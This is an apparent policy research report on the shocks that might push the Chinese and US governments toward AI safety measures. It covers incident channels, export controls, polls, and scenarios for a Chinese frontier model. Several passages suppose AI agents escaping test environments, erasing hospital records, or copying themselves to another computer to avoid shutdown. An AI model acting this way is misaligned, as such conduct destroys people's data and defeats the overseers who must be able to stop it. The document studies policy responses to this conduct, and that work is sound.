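Relations were improving for reasons that had little to do with AI. In 2025 the two governments fought a trade war that hurt both. In 2026 they set up a Board of Trade, planned to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Leaders who meet three times in a year need things to announce, and a dialogue is easy to agree to. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI talks as one result of a visit that had strengthened a "relationship of strategic stability", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

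Xi may also have agreed to talk about AI safety partly to protect China's supply of chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs Trump's goodwill to stop further export controls, because others in his administration want more of them.

Better relations alone do not explain why AI was on the list. Biden and Xi were also trying to repair relations in 2023 and 2024, but their efforts produced only one meeting in Geneva and a sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump's officials were at first less interested in AI safety than Biden's, but they changed their position within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The July break-ins cannot explain the dialogue, which the leaders had agreed on in May, but they better explain the incident channel. Bessent's list of likely subjects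 included AI agents that nobody can control, and the July attack had just shown how easily such an accident could look like an act of war. Hotlines had been under discussion since at least the spring, so the break-ins probably strengthened the case for an existing proposal.

The scares seem to have mattered more in Washington than in Beijing. China had already held talks on AI in 2024 and had wanted a calmer relationship before Mythos or the break-ins, while the Trump administration had to reverse itself. The best test of how much either government fears an AI accident may come after the trade truce expires in January. If the truce collapses and officials keep building the channel anyway, they will have shown that they want it for its own sake.

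## What would alarm the Chinese leadership further

Before Claude Mythos and the summer's break-ins, Xi Jinping had already asked for systems to control AI, and his government kept promoting the technology afterward. To change the government's approach, a new scare would probably have to threaten something the leadership already works hard to protect: the party's rule, essential services, order at home, jobs, command of the armed forces, or China's strength relative to the United States.

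China's past disasters suggest that the strength of Beijing's reaction would depend on whether accurate news reached top leaders, whether the cause was clear, whether a remedy was ready, and how much that remedy would slow economic growth.

The last answer depends on who has to slow down. China's core AI industry is worth about 1.2 trillion yuan ($178 billion), according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the economy, and leaders hope for much more growth from factories, banks and hospitals that use AI. Holding back a few frontier developers would therefore cost far less, at least at first, than making everyone else stop using their products.

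| Event | Would leaders hear the truth? | Clear cause? | Remedy ready? | Cost to growth | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps protesters organize and evade censors | Yes, quickly | Mostly | Yes | Low | Tighter control of apps and content |
| An AI attack stops payments or power | Yes, but perhaps not the cause | Attackers may stay hidden | Partly | Low for defence, high for broad limits | Better defences, a firmer hold on models that can hack |
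| A Chinese agent does serious harm in China | Doubtful | Yes, if records survive | Partly | Moderate | Punishments, inspections, binding rules on agents |
| Youth unemployment jumps | Yes | No | Weak | High | Slower use of AI in some industries |
| An AI error in a military crisis | Doubtful | Rarely | Partly | Almost none | Quiet changes to command |
| American AI begins to improve itself rapidly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for racing | None at first | Crash program |

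These are estimates, since none of the six events has fully happened yet.

### Party rule

If unpaid workers protested in several cities and an AI agent helped them organize, it would get Xi's attention even if nobody was hurt. The agent might rewrite each banned post faster than censors could delete it, choose meeting places and warn people where the police were. Chinese censors care most about stopping crowds from forming, and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put political security first among the dangers of AI. In May 2023, Xi chaired a National Security Commission meeting on AI that also called for efforts to "safeguard political security", the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

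The news would travel fast because security agencies exist to find such threats, and they would be more likely to exaggerate this one than to hide it. They would also have a remedy, since companies already have to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before releasing them. Developers have also adapted to the censors' demands. The nonprofit SpeechMap.ai found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 released in May 2025 was more strictly controlled than any of the company's earlier models, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*.

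Beijing would probably shut down the app, arrest the organizers and extend its content rules to agents. This would do little to prevent loss of control, because a model can comply with every censorship rule and still break out of a test environment. But if the protesters had used a Chinese open-weight model and removed its censorship, leaders would have a strong political reason to stop companies from publishing model weights, which would also reduce other dangers.

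### Essential services

An attack run by AI agents could stop mobile payments in three provinces for two days. Leaders would hear about the failure at once, but the payment company's managers might blame a faulty update to save their jobs. Investigators might also find signs that AI was used without learning who had ordered the attack.

Beijing's policy is adding to the risk. After DeepSeek's success, leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster across critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes cybersecurity at China's state-owned companies as notoriously poor. The programmers who built a WeChat worm in September showed that even a small team might be able to exploit such weaknesses.

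Officials have already started to respond. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The same month, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

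An export ban would make it harder for foreigners to get such tools and use them against China, but it would leave Chinese security agencies free to use them. A real attack would probably lead Beijing to order more inspections, use more AI for defence and tighten its control of powerful models. If the evidence pointed to the United States, Chinese leaders would have another reason to want better models of their own.

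### A Chinese accident that nobody can blame on foreigners

An accident with a Chinese model is the event most likely to produce strict rules on loss of control. For example, a company's agent might escape during an internal test and erase patient records at a dozen hospitals. Chinese leaders could not plausibly dismiss the danger as an American trick, and developing AI faster would not fix it.

Chinese officials have warned of a smaller version of this accident. When the OpenClaw agent became popular early in 2026, the national computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data, as Zhang and colleagues report. That June, Premier Li Qiang said humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

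However, leaders might not learn what had happened. The company would know first, followed by local officials who had probably invested in it, and both would be tempted to call the accident an ordinary software fault. China acted quickly after Fukushima and He Jiankui's experiment partly because both were already international news. Outside commentators pressed for open investigations after the Wenzhou train crash and the Tianjin explosions, but work by the China Media Project suggests that Xi's crackdown on online influencers has left fewer people able to do so. Leaders may be most likely to hear the truth if the victims have powerful friends. Hospitals might also report an accident honestly, because they answer to the health authorities, who would have no reason to protect an AI company.

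Part of the remedy already exists in emergency guidelines that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published in September 2025. They sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. By mid-September 2026 the government was also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which leaders could make stricter or introduce sooner. If they followed their usual pattern after disasters, binding rules would come within a year or two. A demanding standard would slow the campaign to put agents into nearly every industry, but leaders could tolerate that.

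### Jobs for the young

In July 2026, 17.9 percent of Chinese aged 16 to 24 were unemployed, and a record 12.7 million graduates were due to enter the workforce that year, according to Il Foglio's *Beijing is staking everything on AI* (2026). If large employers stopped hiring junior staff, the rate could pass 25 percent in a later summer. This would happen much more slowly than a cyberattack, but it would affect millions of educated young people.

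Concern about jobs has already led China's cabinet, the State Council, to urge caution in deploying AI. In guidelines issued on 23 October, it told local governments to "exercise prudence" over how widely and quickly they deploy AI in labor-intensive industries. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* says that no body this senior had made such a clear call before. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) reports that the guidelines also encourage companies to set up an "unemployment buffer period", warning workers in advance and helping them retrain or find other jobs. But the same guidelines ask universities to expand AI courses "at an exceptional pace".

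It would be hard to show that AI had caused a jump in unemployment. Analysts cited by Il Foglio do not consider AI the main cause of the current unemployment problem, which began years earlier. The public might not see accurate figures either. In 2023 the government stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate for several months after it reached a record 21.3 percent, then resumed with a new measure that left out students.

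The remedies are also weak. Economists surveyed by Sinification doubt that the government can pay for enough retraining and social security, and one warns that reforms could take 10 to 20 years. Huang Yiping of Peking University fears a vicious circle in which lower wages weaken demand and companies respond by replacing more workers with AI.

The party has been through worse job losses before. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and the government continued with its market reforms. Another jump in unemployment would probably lead the government to limit the use of AI in call centres and factories, but developers could go on training more powerful models.

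### An AI error in a military crisis

During a confrontation near Taiwan, an AI system might mistake a foreign exercise for an attack, and a Chinese ship might follow its advice to fire. China's armed forces want AI because it could help them decide faster than an enemy. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes their plan to modernize in three overlapping phases, ending with "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the military.

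Beijing already accepts in principle that humans should keep control. In 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (the speech is in MIRI's collection of Chinese statements). A rule that an officer must approve every attack would be easy to write, but it would help much less if the officer had thirty seconds to check a warning and no other source of information.

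Xi might also get a misleading account of the error. Each officer in the chain would have a reason to protect himself, and investigators would struggle to separate the machine's mistake from the decision to trust it. The leadership would probably respond in secret, perhaps by requiring confirmation from a second source before anyone fires. Such a rule would hardly affect economic growth, but the military would lose some of the speed it wanted. Leaders might also take crisis hotlines with Washington more seriously.

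### Why an American breakthrough could start a crash program

An American success might alarm the Chinese leadership most. For example, a company in California might announce that its AI has designed a much better successor with almost no human help, and that the American government will use it first. Xi would hear about it at once, and the cause would be obvious. Leaders could respond in a familiar way, by putting money, chips and the best researchers into one national project. The spending might even help growth for a while.

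A crisis with such easy answers would produce a fast reaction, but probably not a cautious one. As in Tan's model of an AI race, a government has reason to hold back only if its own restraint lowers the risk. Slowing a Chinese laboratory would not make the American system safer, and it would leave China weaker if that system worked.

China's history suggests the same. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that Chinese leaders responded to AlphaGo by seeing AI as something to seize rather than fear, though some of their planning had started earlier. Chinese officials have long repeated a saying, which Mao adapted from Stalin, that those who fall behind get beaten. China also has experience with secret projects such as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which developed nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Some of its scientists could not describe their work until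 decades later.

A crash program would have trouble getting enough chips. The largest known Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 computing operations, a fifth of the threshold in Biden's old executive order, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The government could take computing power from several companies and give it to one laboratory, but it would still be under pressure to save time by skipping safety tests.

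Beijing has tolerated an American lead before. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that Chinese models consistently scored below American ones in evaluations over the previous year. A lead that kept growing by itself would be much more frightening. Chinese leaders might still negotiate if somebody they trusted convinced them that the American company could also lose control of its system.

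### Experts, tests and visitors

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are the obvious people to warn the Chinese leadership about AI risk. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and his research helped form the intellectual basis for China's policy of regulating AI systems according to their risk. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In April 2026 Zeng said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

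These warnings are probably not meant to impress foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that three other senior scientists mostly spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences, though it suggests that some experts may talk about safety to look farsighted. Scientists who warn about AI also don't always advise restraint. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but later said that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt a spear.

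Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk points out that everyone who knows enough to brief the government on frontier models also has a stake in the AI race. A scientist whose laboratory needs chips could honestly describe an American breakthrough as dangerous and then ask for more chips.

Politburo study sessions usually include a lecture by a specialist, which gives experts their most direct access to the leadership. Xi's remarks at a session can also shape later policy, as his April 2025 request for early-warning systems did. But the leadership chooses the subjects, so a session on AI safety may show that Xi is already interested rather than change his mind.

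Test results could be more persuasive, especially if they came from a Chinese institute that nobody could accuse of working for the US government. CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and judged two to be high-risk. One of its concerns was how often the models helped non-experts produce complete attack code. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed "yellow lines", where developers would add protections, and "red lines", where they might have to stop developing or releasing a model.

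Leaders will not see many such results if companies keep them private. Only three of thirteen Chinese developers in a survey by Concordia AI had published any risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. If the Shanghai laboratory showed Politburo members a Chinese model copying itself to another computer to avoid being shut down, they would have clear evidence of the danger without anyone being harmed. They could still decide that better security would solve the problem and let AI development continue.

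Foreigners can help raise the leadership's concern to some extent. In April 2026 three American researchers, two of them former officials, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing talking about loss of control. They report in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) that they met officials, researchers and people from industry, and found a basis for structured dialogue. They write much more about what they told their hosts than about what they heard. Their account is good evidence that Chinese experts and officials were willing to discuss loss of control, but weak evidence that any of them wanted to slow AI down.

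### What the Chinese public thinks

Chinese leaders are under little public pressure to restrain AI. More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents see it as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Asterisk cites. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives a lower Chinese figure of 69 percent, from a survey it does not name. In a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 88 percent of Chinese respondents said they intentionally used AI, compared with 48 percent of Americans.

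Asterisk's essay argues that some of this enthusiasm is really fear. Many families learned from the layoffs of the 1990s that the state would not rescue people who failed to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they fear there won't be another. Someone who thinks AI will take her job may still call it beneficial, because learning to use it seems the only way to stay employed.

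This is plausible, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people around the world often feel both excited and nervous about AI. But most surveys do not ask Chinese respondents why they approve of AI, so nobody knows how many of them are afraid. If fear explains much of the approval, that approval could fade quickly once people had learned to use AI and lost their jobs anyway.

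### Three futures for a Chinese Mythos

Even without an accident, Beijing may soon have to decide how to handle a Chinese model as good as Claude Mythos. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in June that China would have one before the end of 2026. IAPS, an American think tank, expects one in February 2027, according to a ChinaTalk podcast. In July, four ChinaTalk staff members used a hypothetical Z.ai model, GLM 6, to describe three ways the government might respond.

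**Unrestricted release.** Z.ai publishes GLM 6's parameters, as it usually does with its models, and within days people discover how well it hacks. Beijing likes the foreign customers but worries about attacks at home. It takes no action against GLM 6 but checks later models more closely. This could happen simply because nobody tested GLM 6's hacking ability before its release. Xi's praise for open source would make officials slower to intervene.

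**State-managed access.** This scenario most likely starts with the company warning regulators early, before anyone else, to avoid being punished later. Ministries and big state companies, such as the electricity grid operator, then use the model to repair their own systems, much as Anthropic's partners used Mythos. Officials keep testing the model because none of them wants to be blamed for a disaster. They allow a wider release months later, by which time American models have pulled further ahead.

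Under **nationalization**, security agencies learn of the model first and keep the full version for the government, while the public gets a weakened one. The company survives as a favored contractor. Beijing would be drawn to this if it saw the model as a decisive weapon that dissidents and foreigners must not have.

| Staff member | Unrestricted release | State-managed access | Nationalization |
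|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider argues that giving away a powerful model would bring small benefits to many, while the harm would fall on influential security agencies. Zakaria considers unrestricted release more likely because Kimi K3 came out without visible scrutiny. Zhang thinks a model would be easier to hide than the secret factories of Mao's time, since satellite pictures don't show what a data centre is doing.

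State-managed access and nationalization would both keep the model from criminals for a while, but in ChinaTalk's stories about each, Chinese spies use it to attack other countries. A government can be cautious about releasing a model and still be eager to use it.

Only an unrestricted release of open weights would be irreversible. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it controlled the servers the model ran on. A similar order to Z.ai would stop new downloads from its site, but anyone who already had the weights could keep copying and sharing them. Z.ai could still withdraw GLM 6 if it released the model only through its own website and apps.

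Guests on ChinaTalk's podcast discussed whether this matters much if only a data centre can run such a model. A model with more than a trillion parameters is too large for an ordinary home computer, but a criminal group could still run one if it could rent enough chips, and the hardware will probably get cheaper.

Beijing has moved away from unrestricted release since July. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed requiring a licence to export the parameters or core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).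 The rule would thus push companies towards offering access they can withdraw. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their best models before the rule is final.

Companies began changing their releases before the rule was final. By mid-November, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities, and Alibaba had withheld the parameters of its latest flagship Qwen model. This is the closest Chinese policy has come to limiting a dangerous ability at the expense of its AI industry. Companies had reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

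Safety was probably only part of the motive for the controls on frontier models. ChinaTalk reads them mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and some Chinese developers had already started closing their models to make money. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so yet.

### Does Beijing need waking?

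MIRI's collection of statements suggests that China's leaders already understand the danger. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. Xi, Li Qiang and the Foreign Ministry have called for international rules. If they mean it, the main thing missing is an American government willing to negotiate, and another scare in China would make little difference.

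But making these statements required no sacrifice, and MIRI chose them to show that China wants to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied China's network of AI safety researchers and found that the leadership's immediate priority is still to use AI for economic growth. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

People who favor development and people who favor security can both quote Xi, because his doctrine demands both. He said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition of development. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government sees the tension between the two and has not decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

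In November, the companies weakened their models' hacking abilities within weeks of a draft rule. This supports the skeptical view, because it suggests that Beijing could have had this restraint much earlier if it had wanted it. But Beijing did eventually ask for it without a disaster on Chinese soil, which weakens that view. Beijing may need less of a shock to act on hackers, who threaten the state directly, than on loss of control, which has not yet hurt anyone important in China. Better evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously would be officials withholding a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, even from their own security agencies, until it had passed tests for loss of control, while American companies were selling comparable models.

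## What would move the US government further

Many more people can start or stop a policy in the United States than in China, where bad news about AI has to reach a few leaders, who can then order almost anyone to act. An event that doesn't move the US president might still prompt a Senate committee or a state court to act.

The size of the event may matter less than one would expect. In June 2026 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) asked a panel in Dublin which "shock event" governments could not ignore. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes the moderator, Simon MacDougall, as saying that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also mattered. The British and Irish panellists compared AI cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of essential services such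 as banking. In the United States, each would probably come to the attention of different officials first.

### The president

Donald Trump has changed course quickly when an event upset him personally or frightened investors. He had long opposed attacking Syria, but in April 2017, pictures of Syrian children killed in a chemical attack helped persuade him to bomb a Syrian air base within days. In April 2025, he suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, because the bond market was falling.

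An AI failure at a large bank might affect Trump in both ways. Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford, told the IAPP panel that a government may have to step in once people lose confidence in a bank, and recalled that Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within 48 hours. If AI agents froze millions of accounts on a Friday, Trump would hear from angry customers and worried bankers before the markets opened on Monday.

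But a fall in share prices could also push Trump away from restraint. When DeepSeek's success made Nvidia's shares fall sharply, he took it as a reason to compete harder. A market shock would favor restraint only if investors were afraid of AI itself, and many of them own shares in AI companies.

Advisers President Trump trusts could make the case for restraint, but the most important ones say that competition with China rules it out. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank points out that Chinese cooperation could change this. If Bessent meant what he said and wasn't just using China as an excuse, proof that Beijing was holding back a powerful model might move the White House more than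 another American accident would.

### Congress

Members of Congress respond to people who can describe what happened to them, especially if somebody has already written a bill. In February 2009 a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, far fewer than died in many earlier air disasters. The victims' families lobbied for tougher standards for airline pilots, and Congress passed them 18 months after the crash. Most new co-pilots now need 1,500 hours of flying experience, although both pilots of the crashed plane had more than that.

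The best AI example is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, campaigned for the bill, as did First Lady Melania Trump. Large platforms including Meta supported it, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

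Whitehead told the IAPP panel that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". In September 2025, parents told a Senate subcommittee about teenagers who had killed or hurt themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of congressional staff, 43 percent expected the current Congress to pass protections for children online and 11 percent expected it to pass a federal AI framework.

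Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute warned the panel that harm to children can be hard to prove, because their conversations with chatbots are often private. Campaigners against social media needed whistleblowers and companies' internal studies before governments would act. A law passed in response to harm to children might also do nothing about loss of control, since checking chatbot users' ages does not stop an agent from breaking out of a test.

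No accident involving loss of control has yet produced a sympathetic witness. The main victim in July 2026 was Hugging Face, a technology company that lost very little. Senators would find it much harder to ignore a patient whose operation went wrong because an escaped agent had altered hospital records. They could respond by voting for the bills to create a federal AI regulator.

Party politics could still block those bills. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position on AI. Cooperation became harder as legislators tied AI to older partisan disputes, lobbyists organized, and proposals moved from vague principles to strict rules. The study relies on a few cases and a survey of 129 legislators, about 2 percent of those invited, so it is only suggestive. But it implies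 that an accident would do more to advance regulation if members of both parties could discuss it without reopening an old argument about policing or unions.

### Security agencies

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American security specialists, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Its announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that most already put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer its 70 questions.

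The events that frighten AI researchers may not frighten security officials. If a model copied itself to another computer, a researcher might see the beginning of a disaster, while an intelligence officer might see an odd fault that the company had already fixed. An AI system that found a previously unknown way into the Pentagon's networks would alarm both.

The theft of a leading American model would alarm the agencies most directly, but the obvious response would be to guard AI laboratories better and develop the next model faster. In March 1950, a few weeks after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, President Harry Truman declared work on the hydrogen bomb a matter of the highest urgency.

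An attack on the power grid would mostly lead to stronger defences, as the Mythos scare did, unless the attack showed that an American company had lost control of its own agents. Evidence of biological misuse is more likely to lead to limits on AI models. If the FBI found that a terrorist group had used an American chatbot to design a virus, officials could demand stronger safeguards on every model without helping a rival country.

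Secrecy is the main obstacle, because agencies might classify the evidence and keep it from the public and most of Congress. They may also want to use a dangerous AI ability themselves. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a warning would help. If the president's daily intelligence briefing had listed three warning signs in the spring, he would find it harder to dismiss a report in the autumn that two had appeared.

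### States and courts

A lawsuit can change a company's behavior before a court decides who was at fault. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. That autumn, facing several lawsuits and pressure from regulators, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, even though it had many young users. The family settled in January 2026, so the case did not decide who is legally responsible for what a chatbot says.

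Loss of control could follow the same route, and California is already trying it by suing OpenAI over the July attack. State laws may also give courts better evidence. For example, the Center for American Progress notes that Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

The main threat to this route is a federal law that overrides the states, which Trump wants. Congressional staff do not seem eager to pass one. In a survey described in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57 percent of the aides who responded favored a mix of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties.

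Local officials can also slow AI down for reasons unrelated to its safety. A county that refuses permission for a data centre because of noise or electricity prices reduces the computing power available for AI, at least until the company finds another site. These officials' views can change quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. ChatGPT is the most likely cause, but the study could not rule out others.

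### What voters think

Americans were wary of AI well before the break-ins. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of them were more concerned than excited about it, up from 37 percent in 2021. In an NBC News survey in March 2026, AI was more popular than only two of the other topics, the Democratic Party and Iran (Smith, 2026). A few weeks later, more than half of YouGov's respondents described themselves as cautious about AI (YouGov, 2026).

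Two large polls followed the break-ins, one by the Associated Press and the research group NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and the other by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
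| NBC News, March 2026 | Registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% the opposite |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Which words describe how you feel about advances in AI? (several allowed) | 54% cautious, 47% concerned |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
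| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

The questions, which the table paraphrases, differ too much to show whether opinion changed after July. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked the same questions repeatedly. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026, although the summary gives no sample sizes.

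Navigator also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Most of the increase came well after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, while AI executives were asking for a slowdown and candidates were arguing about data centres. The attack may have contributed, but it did not by itself make AI a leading issue.

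Even in October, AI ranked about level with crime and taxes and far behind the cost of living, which 61 percent chose. A politician who ignored AI would still have risked little. In an AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party would handle AI well.

Voters rejected some of Trump's reasoning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

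Support for strict measures also looked broad. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds backed a congressional proposal for a pause. But support might shrink once opponents started talking about lost jobs and falling pensions.

### What persuades legislators and officials

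We have very little good evidence on what would change an American official's mind about AI risk. The best experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), tested whether state legislators would pay attention to AI at all. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. According to The Living Library, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

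Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on further material or signed up for a webinar. In relative terms, engagement was 28 percent higher than in the control group among offices sent expert information, and 34 percent higher among those sent a story. It made no difference whether the email presented AI as an ethical problem or as a matter of economic competition.

The experiment measured clicks, which are weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and an assistant may have done the clicking. It also took place before ChatGPT was released and did not cover loss of control. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories sometimes weakened state legislators' support for childcare policies.

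Most other studies test the public:

- Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried out messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearby harms, such as those to jobs and children, instead of extinction.
- Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes from focus groups in July and August. The version that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with present problems, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and only then raised future catastrophes.
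- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, with the largest changes among people who knew least about the subject. There seems to have been no comparison group, and people who attend such talks are hardly typical.

Politicians may also need to see that their colleagues agree. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, started briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and had more than 100 public supporters by February 2026. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says support spread faster once members saw colleagues they trusted taking part. This is a campaign's account of its own success, but it fits Yudkowsky's idea that people often fail to act because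 they fear looking foolish. A wake-up event might work partly by making it safe for politicians to say what they already suspect.

### Why preparation matters

The Transportation Security Administration, which protects pipelines as well as airports, relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline companies before the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered the most important pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. It could move quickly because it already had the legal power to issue the order and some of its text. Congress passed a much broader reporting law in March 2022, but officials were still writing the detailed rules at the end of 2025.

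Preparation can also fail if it assumes the wrong disaster. Influenza was at the top of Britain's official risk list from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that governments imagine many different crises and ask what they would need to be able to do in each. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, and one agency would have to take charge and have the power to make the cloud company shut the model down.

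In a small trial of this method, meant mostly to show how it works, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities. They judged that existing institutions could deal with parts of an AI cyberattack or biological attack, but were much less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, and one missing capability could make the whole response fail. The result suggests that a government frightened by an escaped model would be tempted to treat the escape as a hacking problem, because it already has agencies and plans for hacking.

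### From a near miss to a new rule

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for filling this gap. Ortega, then at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, borrowed from the rules for nuclear plants, aircraft and dangerous biological research. An invented near miss at an Ohio water company shows how the plan would work.

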